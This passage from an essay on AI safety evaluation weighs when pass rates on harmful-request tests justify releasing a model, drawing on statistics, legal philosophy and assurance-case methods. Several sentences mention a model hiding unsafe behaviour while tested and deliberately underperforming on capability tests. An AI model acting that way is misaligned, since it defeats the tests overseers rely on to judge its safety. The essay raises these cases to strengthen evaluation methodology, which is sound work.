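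Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants AI safety researchers to adopt Mayo's attitude and treat safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests. On this approach, the 0.1% of cases that a model failed are more informative than a score of 99.9%. Navaie also warns that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Such a model would pass whether or not it was safe, so the test wouldn't be severe. Outside checks could help reveal weak tests, but they seem uncommon. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, third-party audit or external red-team study of its main claim, though with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28%.

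### Deming on fixed populations and future processes

In "On Probability as a Basis for Action" (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming explained why even a perfect sample can leave the main question unanswered. He distinguished two kinds of study by what people will do with the results. In an enumerative study, they will act on the things they sampled from, such as a shipment of wool on which a customs office must charge duty. In an analytic study, they will act on the process that produced those things, for example by choosing a variety of wheat to plant next year.

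Deming's test for telling them apart was to imagine examining everything on the list. If the customs office weighs and tests every bale, it has its answer, apart from errors of measurement. But a farmer who measures every plant in last year's field still doesn't know which variety will do best next year, when the weather will be different. Statistical theory gives a margin of error for having examined only some of the bales or plants, but not for the difference between last year and next year, which is often the larger uncertainty. Deming thought people had to judge that uncertainty from their knowledge of the subject.

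Estimating a model's harm rate on a pool of 50,000 requests is an enumerative problem. The developer could eliminate the sampling error by sending the model all 50,000. Deciding whether to release the model is an analytic problem, because next month's users will write requests that aren't in the pool. Even after sending the whole pool, the developer would know no more about how far those new requests will differ from the old ones.

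The developer may still have evidence about use. A farmer who knows how two crop varieties respond to drought, and has grown both in wet and dry years, has reasons for a prediction even though no formula gives its margin of error. Deming's distinction shows that statistics alone can't justify such a prediction, but it leaves open whether statistics and other reasons together can.

### The spectator who may not have paid

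Courts face a similar problem when the only evidence against someone is a statistic. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described the best-known example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organiser issued no tickets and has no witnesses. He picks one spectator and sues him for the price of admission. In a civil case, he has to show only that his claim is more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%.

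Most people think the organiser should lose. If he could win this case, he could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. A higher probability doesn't seem to help, since many people would feel the same if only ten spectators had paid. Yet they would accept the word of an eyewitness who saw the man climb the fence, even if such witnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time. So the problem with the statistic seems to be something other than a low probability, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

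In "Liability and Individualized Evidence" (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that individualized evidence is causally connected to the fact it supports. If the man climbed the fence, that caused the witness to say he did, but it played no comparable role in causing most of the crowd not to have paid.

In "Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge" (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher appeal to sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the man had paid, the witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They think sensitivity matters to the law because of incentives. If courts relied on attendance figures, paying would barely protect a spectator from losing in court, so he would have less reason to pay.

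In *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), Martin Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the witness was wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge, but no special explanation is needed if the spectator turns out to have paid, because 499 people did.

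Others doubt that anything is missing. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, in "Legal Probabilism" (2019), give a qualified defence of the idea that legal proof is a matter of probability. Someone who agrees can explain the discomfort with statistical evidence in other ways. An organiser who offers only attendance figures may not have looked for better evidence, or may have found some that hurt his case, and either possibility should affect the probability of his claim. Courts may also have policy reasons for refusing to decide on such figures, even when the figures make a claim probable.

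The puzzle carries over to AI only in part, because a pass rate comes from observing the model, whereas the 50.1% comes entirely from facts about the crowd. If the claim is that the model's harm rate on the pool is below 1%, the test has the kind of causal connection Thomson wants, since whatever makes the model refuse harmful requests also caused the refusals in the test. The result is also sensitive, because a model with a harm rate of 1% would have given at least one harmful answer 99.5% of the time. Smith's condition is harder to meet. If a model with a harm rate of 1% passes, the reason may just be chance in which prompts were drawn, which needs no special explanation.

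The claim that this release will cause no catastrophe is much more like the claim against the spectator. Suppose the model would cause a catastrophe in one conversation in a million. It would still have a 99.95% chance of getting through 520 prompts without causing one, but would probably cause one within a few million conversations after release. So the developer would almost certainly have seen the same result whether or not the model was going to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, even though she would be foolish to borrow against her winnings.

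A developer relies even more on facts about a group when it argues that earlier models of the same kind have done no serious harm. That record may be a sensible basis for prior odds, but it would be the same if this model were the exception. The same incentive problem also arises, because a developer would gain little by making its own model safer if regulators approved models based on the whole industry's record.

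Unlike a court that finds against a spectator, a regulator who delays a model doesn't declare that anyone did something wrong. A decision based on probabilities alone is easier to accept when it doesn't involve such a declaration. This favours the more modest claim that a regulator can act on a pass rate without asserting that the model is safe.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

If releasing a model means taking a calculated risk, someone has to decide how large a risk is acceptable. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make this kind of decision whenever they accept a hypothesis. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) explains his argument. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner's examples were a drug that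 might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. People rightly want much stronger evidence about the drug. Philosophers now call the chance of being wrong in such cases inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a monkey. The doctor may reasonably refuse a risk that the veterinarian takes. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would be making one decision for both.

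Jeffrey's division of labour fits the idea that statistical predictions only justify acting under risk. The people who test a model would publish probabilities, and each user would weigh them against its own possible losses. A company using the model to draft advertisements and another using it to run laboratory equipment could accept the same test report and make opposite decisions, without anyone having to assert that the model is safe.

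The difficulty with this view is that testers have to accept some claims before they can calculate any probability. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability accepts a hypothesis about its value. Karaca describes later versions of this objection from Heather Douglas and Daniel Steel, who point out that scientists also accept data, methods and background assumptions that can be wrong. A tester who treats ten wordings of each request as independent will report an upper bound of 0.57%, while one who treats them as copies will report 5.6%. Choosing between these assumptions involves a view about which mistake would be worse.

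Karaca finds the same problem in how developers build classifiers, programs that sort cases into two groups. Before training a classifier to detect cancer, developers have to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm, which is a judgement about people's welfare. Many safety tests use a classifier to sort a model's answers into harmful and harmless. If Karaca is right, the pass rates from these tests already depend on a value judgement before anyone decides how to act on them.

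In a similar debate about climate models, Wendy Parker argued that critics exaggerate how much social values affect estimates of uncertainty. Testers can limit the influence of such judgements by reporting results under several assumptions, though someone still has to choose which assumptions to include. If testers report both 0.57% and 5.6% and explain the difference, they leave more of the decision to the people who bear the risk.

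### The human prediction behind a deployment

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky raise the same doubt about the linking assumption. They point out that this assumption is itself a prediction, based on people's experience of how closely earlier tests resembled real use, and needs its own justification.

Suppose a developer has tested ten earlier products, and for nine of them, users' requests resembled the test prompts. The developer predicts that the same will happen with the eleventh. The sample behind this prediction is the ten earlier products. Even if the developer has already sent 520 prompts to the new model, sending another 5,000 would not enlarge that sample.

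Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well trained models generalize, can't justify the prediction. It usually assumes that the training data, the test data and the cases met in deployment all come from one distribution, which is what the developer needs to show. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that any attempt to prove the prediction reliable in this way is circular. This is a form of David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify the belief that the future will resemble the past.

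Hume's problem affects every prediction from experience. If it were the only objection, a prediction based on a pass rate would be no less justified than other scientific predictions. Ratti explains in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* that people ordinarily get past the problem by assuming that nature is uniform. That assumption is too vague by itself, because the future could resemble the past in only some ways, so people also need assumptions about which patterns will last. Spelda and Stritecky think the uniformity assumption is especially doubtful where adversaries are trying to make the model fail. Hostile users look for requests that the developer forgot to test.

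Spelda and Stritecky propose a more modest justification, which they take from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. Instead of trying to prove that one method of prediction is reliable, a person can keep a record of how well several methods have done and give more weight to the successful ones. With *m* methods and *n* past predictions, each scored from 0 to 1, the average score of this strategy falls short of the best method's by at most:

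1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*)

The shortfall shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, whatever the world is like. The strategy is therefore optimal in the long run among the available methods, though all of them may be poor.

The guarantee is weak when there are few past cases. With four methods and 1,000 predictions, the strategy scores at most about 0.07 below the best method. With 20 predictions, the limit is 0.47, almost half the scale. If each release counts as one prediction, a developer would need many releases before the guarantee was useful in practice.

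Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, apply their argument to large language models, starting from a problem in testing ordinary software. A program with 60 yes-or-no branches in a row can have more than a billion billion paths, and checking them all at a million paths a second would take over 36,000 years. Testers therefore try some of the paths and infer how reliable the whole program is, which requires an assumption about how errors are spread over the untested paths. Spelda and Stritecky argue that a developer makes the same kind of inference from a limited sample of a model's answers, and that the resulting prediction cannot guarantee the model's behaviour.

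This argument is better at showing that a prediction isn't guaranteed than at showing that it lacks evidence. An assumption about untested paths can be better or worse supported, and a prediction can be well founded without being guaranteed. When a developer has no support for the assumption beyond the test result itself, the argument gives its strongest support to the view that statistical predictions only justify acting under risk.

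A related worry is that AI models change faster than researchers can learn about them. Researchers can expect next year's swans to be much like this year's, but a developer may replace a language model before other researchers have checked the results of tests on it. A finding about Claude Opus 4.1 does not automatically apply to Claude Opus 5, even though their names make them sound like versions of the same thing.

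In one respect, though, models are more stable than swans. A developer can release an exact copy of the model it tested, which no factory can do with its products. The test result still applies to that copy, although its users and the software around it may change. But if someone trains the model further, it becomes a different model, and the earlier result no longer describes it. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training, and in which even harmless examples could weaken it.

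Frequent replacement also makes it harder to support the linking assumption with a record of past successes. A developer that replaces its model every few months has little time to compare each model's behaviour in use with its test results. By the time it has enough comparisons to learn from, most will be about models it no longer offers.

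## The view that a pass rate is evidence only once its assumptions are argued for

The linking assumption is a problem for both views so far. People who measure evidence by likelihood ratios need it to estimate how probable a clean result is for a model that is unsafe in use. People who follow Neyman count it as part of the calculated risk. A middle view holds that the assumption is an ordinary claim, which a developer may or may not succeed in supporting. On this view, a pass rate is evidence about deployment only when combined with premises that have their own support.

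Driving tests depend on assumptions of this kind. An examiner watches a learner for forty minutes on local roads in daylight, and the licence then lets her drive on motorways at night. Her pass is a good reason to allow this only if people who drive well for an examiner also tend to drive well elsewhere. Evidence for that has to come from outside the test, for example from accident records.

### Validity theory

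Psychologists and educational researchers have long had to justify the conclusions they draw about people from test scores. Some of them treat validity as a property of the test, like the accuracy of a thermometer. Others, such as Michael Kane, treat it as a property of the conclusion drawn from the score. A girl's score on an arithmetic exam may support the conclusion that she can add fractions but not that she would make a good accountant.

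Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka apply Kane's approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026. They summarize it in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured performance of a set of models, M(F), and a set of further assumptions, A, together imply the conclusion, I. Anyone who doubts the assumptions therefore has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.

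More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Generalizing from a score to further items from the same source requires only a large enough set of independent random draws that the model did not train on, and sometimes less. Extrapolating to other tests of the same ability also requires that performance hold up when the items or the scoring change. Drawing a conclusion about the ability itself, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call conceptualization, requires that the test capture what people mean by that ability.

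Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The lowest reported error rate on it fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, which suggests that models had become much better at classifying images. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, the same models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also generous, since a model got five guesses for each photograph and only one had to be right. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other images.

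A ranking is little help to a developer who has to show that a harm rate is below some limit. It is more useful in a safety case that compares a new model with an existing system. However, Lee and colleagues point out that many of the systems used as baselines were never formally certified.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's other example resembles an inability argument. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting school grades was 0.19. This low score would show that life outcomes are unpredictable only if one could rule out other explanations, such as problems with the data. The data had three times as many variables as families, and they left out things that mattered. Researchers who later interviewed some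 of the families found a girl whose grades were better than predicted because she had strong support outside her immediate family. A developer who argues that a model can't do something dangerous must likewise rule out other reasons why it failed the test.

### Validating the 520 clean answers

The argument-based approach has four steps: define the conclusion, list the conditions under which it follows, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

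Suppose the developer drew its 520 prompts at random from a pool of 50,000 harmful requests, all in English. It wants to conclude that the model will give harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful requests from the public. To define this conclusion, it has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which product people will use, in which languages, and for how long. The conclusion then breaks down into smaller inferences, each with its own premise:

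| Inference | Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 520 prompts to the pool | The draw was random, and the model did not train on the prompts | Records of the draw and a search of the training data | Copies of the prompts in the training data |
| From the pool to other collections | The model behaves similarly on other requests and under other scoring rules | A similar result on a second collection | A stricter judge who finds harm in answers that passed |
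| From such collections to requests from the public | The collections cover the kinds of request that the public will send | A comparison with requests to an earlier model | No prompts in Hindi, and no long conversations |
| From the harm rate to release | The 1% limit reflects the cost of the harm and is fair to different groups of users | An estimate of how many people a harmful answer would hurt, and how badly | One group that receives most of the harmful answers |

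The developer then checks 300 harmful requests in Hindi and finds 6 harmful answers, a rate of 2%, which is twice the limit. The English result is unchanged, but it no longer supports the conclusion the developer wanted. The developer could fix the model's behaviour in Hindi and test it again, or it could limit both the claim and the release to English. If it narrowed the claim but released the model to everyone, the safety case would not cover the release.

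Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare such an argument to a bridge with several spans. The failure of one span may be enough to invalidate the conclusion. They advise researchers to work on the weakest span, which for this developer is the premise that the prompts cover what the public will ask.

### Declaring assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to demand this kind of argument for tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators think of ways a model could do serious harm, design stand-in tasks that require similar skills, and try to get the model to do them. If it fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. This assumes that the evaluators thought of every important route to harm, that a model failing the stand-in tasks would also fail at the harmful tasks themselves, and that the evaluators got the model to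 perform at its best.

Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can ask experts what an attacker would try, and give themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart didn't see how anyone could justify the assumptions for harm that a model causes on its own. The model might find a route that no human had considered, or deliberately do badly on the test. Predictions about future models need further assumptions, for example that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous capability does.

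Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions with reasons, and that outside experts review them. Regulators could halt development if the reasons were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart think that without good reasons, nobody should draw conclusions about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

This view is stricter than validity theory, in which support comes in degrees and weak support calls for a weaker conclusion. Its strictness may suit a regulator, because a developer can't satisfy a strict rule with a vague promise to be cautious. But the view seems too strict as an account of evidence. If evaluators made a decent but imperfect effort to bring out a dangerous skill and failed, that is still some reason to think the model lacks it.

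### Defeaters and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes the search for weak premises a routine part of building a safety case. They call a reason to doubt some part of the argument a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a harmful answer that a tester obtains the following week.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the program that scored the 520 answers may miss half of the harmful ones.
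- An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the evidence and the claim, as when the model trained on the test prompts.

Bloomfield and Rushby worry that people who build a case for a system will interpret everything in its favour. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters systematically and record the search in the safety case. One method is to write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers from inside and outside the company also look for flaws. They mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

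A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. In Barrett and colleagues' sample safety case, a developer has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking a model offline, but the defeater is evidence that staff won't follow the procedure under pressure. The successful test, like a pass rate, supports a claim about real events only if the test was similar enough to them.

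In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for what they call indefeasible confidence, in which no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Smaller, residual doubts may remain, but someone has to assess the risk from each and explicitly accept it. This brings the middle view close to Neyman's, because accepting a doubt means taking a calculated risk. Here, though, the risk concerns one identified premise, which other people can examine.

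Barrett and colleagues found a doubt that is hard to handle in this way. Nobody can test a model on kinds of cyberattack that nobody understands yet, so their sample case relies on monitoring to detect new kinds after release. The remaining doubt is that the monitoring might be too slow. To assess that risk, experts would have to estimate how likely an unknown kind of attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the safety case depends less on foreseeing particular attacks.

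### How doubt about a premise caps confidence

A likelihood calculation can show how much a doubtful premise matters. Suppose that if the model is unsafe in use, there is a 20% chance that its fault lies outside the test, for example in a language that the prompts don't include. It would then do as well on the test as an acceptable model. Otherwise it gives harmful answers to 1% of the prompts, against 0.5% for an acceptable model, and the likelihood ratio for 520 clean answers is 0.073 as before. The overall ratio is:

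0.8 × 0.073 + 0.2 = 0.26

A developer who began with even odds should now think there is a 21% chance that the model is unsafe, instead of 7%. A longer test would shrink the first term but wouldn't change the 0.2. Even a million clean answers would only reduce the chance to 17%.

A regulator who considers an unsafe release ten times worse than a delay needs a ratio of 0.1 or lower, so no number of clean answers would satisfy her. If the developer showed that the chance of a fault outside the test was only 5%, she should allow the release after 585 clean answers. Supporting that premise would therefore strengthen the safety case more than any number of extra prompts.

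When an argument needs several premises, confidence that all of them are true also can't exceed confidence in the least certain one. Barrett and colleagues consider a claim that a company could take a model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. The company would have to detect the attack within a day, update its safety case within five days, and shut off the model within another day. For illustration, they assign these three claims confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. Confidence in the overall claim then can't exceed 60%, and it is 43% if the three claims are independent.

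Overall confidence falls to 20% once Barrett and colleagues include four side-claims, such as that the test of the shutdown procedure resembled real conditions. They also calculated a lower limit by adding up the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences. The doubts came to more than 100%, so the lower limit was zero.

These methods produce a lower number whenever a developer states another uncertain premise, even if the argument depended on that premise all along. A careful safety case can therefore look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a newer method that accounts for how much the claims depend on one another.

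Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler measure called a Baconian probability, which counts how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved. But nine out of ten would be a poor score if the unresolved defeater was that the model had trained on the test prompts. Numbers like these are more useful for deciding which doubt to work on next than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

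### When a score settles a decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an exact criterion for when a test result is enough to decide what to do. Imagine sorting all the systems that a developer might have built into groups, so that the systems in each group have identical test results. The test settles the decision if, within every group, all the systems call for the same action. If *E* assigns each system its test result and *D* assigns it the right action, the condition is that some function φ satisfies:

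*D* = φ ∘ *E*

In other words, one could look up the right action knowing only the test result.

By this criterion, the 520 clean answers don't settle whether to release the model. Of two models that give the same clean answers, one may behave equally well in Hindi and the other may not, and a regulator who knew this would treat them differently. Further analysis of the 520 answers can't distinguish them, because any statistic calculated from identical results will be identical. The developer therefore needs a new measurement or a justified assumption.

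Mansouri and Arai ran a simulation to show how badly a sound statistical method can do when its assumptions haven't been argued for. They used conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a range wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. The ranges contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantities the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for a quantity that mattered in deployment and that the benchmark hadn't measured. Conformal prediction had worked as designed, but its guarantee applied only to the quantities used to calibrate it.

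When Mansouri and Arai widened the ranges to allow for the unmeasured part, coverage rose to 94.91%. They could do this because they had built the simulation and knew how large that part could be. A developer would have to argue for a limit on its size.

They also looked at real data, though none of it concerned AI safety. In one toxicology dataset, they asked whether a compound's results on seven laboratory tests determined its result on an eighth. By their count, 97.9% of the groups of compounds with identical results on the seven tests contained compounds that differed on the eighth. The seven tests therefore failed the exact criterion, but predicting the majority result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds.

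But little of this accuracy came from the seven tests. Nearly all the compounds had the same result on the eighth test, so always predicting that result would also have led to few errors. By Mansouri and Arai's measure, the best use of the seven tests still left 85% as many errors as always predicting the common result. A developer could similarly overrate a safety test whose predictions are usually right because most models are acceptable.

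Mansouri and Arai cut the errors to 0.027% by running the eighth test whenever the first seven left the answer unclear. The first seven gave a clear answer for only 0.66% of compounds, so nearly all the improvement came from measuring the quantity of interest directly. An AI developer can't easily measure it directly before release, except through a limited trial.

The exact criterion is too strict to define evidence. Even if the public sent only requests from the developer's pool, a model with a 1% harm rate could pass by luck, so a clean result would not settle the decision. Mansouri and Arai offer a looser version that tolerates a small loss from wrong decisions, which is closer to what a regulator needs.

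### What supports the supporting premises?

If every premise needs support, then so does whatever supports it, and so on without end. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, raise a related difficulty for computational reliabilism, the theory that people may trust a model's outputs if a reliable process produced them. Signs of such a process include a history of successful use and the trust of experts. These signs are most informative in a field with settled standards for using models, but new models tend to upset those standards. Grote and colleagues suggest that the theory may therefore assume what it is meant to establish.

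Defeaters raise the same problem, because one can doubt the reasons for dismissing a doubt. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to represent several levels of defeaters in a safety case. In practice, the process stops when nobody can raise another credible doubt. Similarly, a chemist can check her scales against a standard weight without proving that the weight is correct before each measurement.

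This reply is convincing when each step leads to a question that is easier to answer. Checking whether the model trained on the 520 prompts means searching the developer's files, which is much easier than finding out whether the model is safe. The reply is less convincing for the assumption that test items are independent draws from one distribution, which Freiesleben and Zezulka say nobody can test directly. The argument can also be circular. A developer might cite a test to show that a model lacks some ability when the test was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it, and Barrett and colleagues warn developers to check for this.

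The premise that next month's users will resemble last month's ultimately rests on past experience, as Spelda and Stritecky argue. Someone who holds the middle view can accept this and still think a developer who has compared test results with results in deployment over ten releases has better evidence than one who has never made the comparison.

### Listing assumptions without testing them

A developer might respond by writing "we assume that users' requests will resemble our test prompts", adding a paragraph of reasons, and changing nothing else. If the test had a 20% chance of missing an unsafe model's fault, it would still have that chance afterwards. Barrett and colleagues cite experts who fear that, without thorough outside evaluation, safety cases will become a box-checking exercise.

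*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also rejects documentation checklists as a substitute for validation. It proposes that the company providing a model supply evidence of the model's capabilities and known limitations, and that the organization deploying it justify applying that evidence to its own setting. It calls for independent assessment where the possible harm is severe, where people dispute the assumptions, or where an institution's incentives threaten a credible review.

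This is a good objection to bare lists of assumptions, but most people who hold the middle view ask for more than a list. Validity theorists call for evidence against the assumptions as well as for them, and Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop if the reasons given are inadequate. Even a bare list gives outsiders something definite to check. For example, someone who reads that all the prompts were in English can try the model in Hindi.

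Developers may also have to test an assumption more than once. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on models that belong to other companies, which can update them without notice. A company that confirmed in March that its chat assistant refuses harmful requests in Hindi may be relying on a different model by June.

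## What a non-random test set does to the inference

If the developer drew its 520 prompts at random from a pool, hardly anyone disputes that the bound of 0.57% applies to that pool. The three views differ much more when the prompts were not chosen at random, as with most public collections of harmful requests.

### How test sets stop being random

Developers hire experts to write test prompts because a chemist can think of requests that ordinary users can't. But 520 such prompts are a sample of what the chemists imagined. The harm rate on them may be far above the rate in use, because experts concentrate on the worst requests, or far below, because the public finds methods that no expert considered. The test result alone doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

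A developer who downloads an existing collection has the same problem. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares how research goes wrong in psychology and in machine learning. It notes that machine learning researchers often rely on existing datasets because new ones cost so much, and that it is often unclear which population the data represent.

Testers also select prompts for difficulty, since a test that every model passes is useless for comparing models. Selecting this way usually overstates the harm rate in ordinary use, and it can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt. The developer tries 10,000 prompts and builds a test from the 200 or so that produced harmful answers. An identical new model would fail on about four of them, so the failure rate would seem to have fallen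 from 100% to 2%. Real failures are only partly due to chance, so the false improvement is usually smaller.

Filtering for easy scoring tends to make the measured harm rate too low. Judges agree more often on clear cases, so testers drop the ambiguous ones, where models may be most likely to go wrong. If a model does harm on 0.2% of clear requests and 5% of ambiguous ones, and one request in ten is ambiguous, its harm rate is 0.68%, but the filtered test will give an estimate near 0.2%. Practical constraints can have a similar effect. Kaur describes a Chinese version of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, whose makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords because of the filters on commercial models.

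Using a program to turn 52 basic requests into 520 prompts with templates mainly makes the result look more precise than it is. It doesn't necessarily push the estimate up or down.

Reusing a test set makes a model look safer. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 520 prompts and releases one that produces no harmful responses. If every version has a harm rate of 1%, each has a 0.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 10% if their results are independent. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 versions, which raises the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.57% to 1.1%. That correction works only if all 20 versions existed before the first test. If the developer trains each version on the failures of the last, the final result may not generalize much beyond those 520 prompts. However, Freiesleben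 and Zezulka point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the inference remains valid under some dependence between models and test data, although the error bounds can become much wider, so the developer needs a larger test.

### Why a clean result alone gives no bound

Let *Q* be the test distribution, *P* the deployment distribution, and *h*(*x*) the probability that the model does harm on case *x*. The harm rate on the test is the average of *h* under *Q*, and the harm rate in use is the average of *h* under *P*. Suppose someone claims that 520 clean answers show the harm rate in use to be below 50%, whoever the users are. Kaur's proof that no such claim can hold is short:

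1. Choose a set of cases, *A*, that makes up a tiny share ε of the test distribution.
2. Imagine a model that does harm on every case in *A* and on no others. It will pass the test with probability (1 − ε)^520.
3. Imagine users whose requests come from *A* all but a share ε of the time. The harm rate in use is then 1 − ε.

If ε is 0.01%, the model has a 95% chance of a clean result and does harm in 99.99% of uses. A smaller ε brings both figures closer to 100%, so no limit on the harm rate below 100% is safe. A longer test doesn't help, because one can choose a small enough ε for any number of prompts. If the test is a fixed list that a team wrote, the proof is simpler, since *A* can be everything that isn't on the list.

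Nobody expects to meet such a model or such users, but this confidence rests on evidence other than the 520 answers, such as experience that models which refuse a request in one wording usually refuse it in others. The proof shows that the developer needs a premise of this kind, but leaves open how hard the premise is to support.

The same reasoning applies to bad results. All the harm in a test might come from requests that no user will ever send, so a high harm rate in testing does not put a lower limit on the harm rate in use. A developer who dismisses a bad result because the prompts were unrealistic is relying on a linking assumption too, and should have to argue for it.

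### What a linking assumption buys

Suppose the developer can show that the test covers 95% of deployment cases, in the proportions in which they occur, but knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the model does harm every time in the part that the test misses:

harm rate in use ≤ 0.95 × 0.57% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.5%

*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives the general form of this calculation, which Manski published in 1989. If nobody can observe part of a population, the average over the whole population lies between its value if every unobserved case were 0 and its value if every one were 1. If the model does no harm on the cases that the test covers, its harm rate in use is between 0 and 5%. Dominitz and Manski show that, as a single estimate, the midpoint, here 2.5%, has a smaller mean squared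 error in the worst case than the observed rate of 0.

The developer might instead be able to show that the test misses nothing completely but gets the proportions wrong. Suppose no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, so that *P*(*x*) ≤ 10 × *Q*(*x*) for every *x*. Then:

harm rate in use = Σ *P*(*x*)*h*(*x*) ≤ 10 × Σ *Q*(*x*)*h*(*x*) = 10 × harm rate on the test

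The bound becomes 5.7%. This works only if the kinds are narrow enough that the model's harm rate within each is the same in the test and in use. "Requests about chemistry" would be too broad if the test requests were about household cleaners and users asked about explosives.

The two premises give almost the same bound after 520 clean answers, but not after a longer test:

| Premise | Bound after 520 clean answers | Bound after 5,200 clean answers |
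|---|---|---|
| The prompts are a random sample of use | 0.57% | 0.058% |
| No kind of case is over ten times as common in use | 5.7% | 0.58% |
| 5% of use lies outside the test | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

More prompts of the same sort can make up for a test set that has cases in the wrong proportions, but not for one that is missing cases. A developer should therefore find out which problem it has before spending more money on testing.

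A third kind of premise, that the model does at least as much harm on the test pool as in use, would leave the bound at 0.57%. The developer may be able to argue this if it draws its prompts at random from a pool of especially hard requests. The premise is often plausible for prompts that experts designed to provoke harm, but it fails if the public has a trick that the experts didn't know. The developer therefore needs evidence that the prompts are hard for this model and not just for earlier ones.

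### Meng's identity for selected samples

A developer with records of real conversations might have staff pick some for testing. Since the cases are real, this seems much safer than inventing prompts, but the picking can introduce a large error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for it:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

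Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. If the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, ρ is positive when staff tend to pick conversations that the model handles well.

The formula holds for any method of choosing the sample. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between selection and outcome, divided by *f*. That covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no selection is √(*f*(1 − *f*)).

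Suppose staff pick 10,000 conversations from 10 million, so that *f* is 0.001, and ρ is 0.005. The error is then 0.158 × σ. A random sample of *n* conversations typically has an error of about σ/√*n*, so one can ask how many random conversations would do equally well:

effective sample size ≈ *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²) = 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.000025) ≈ 40

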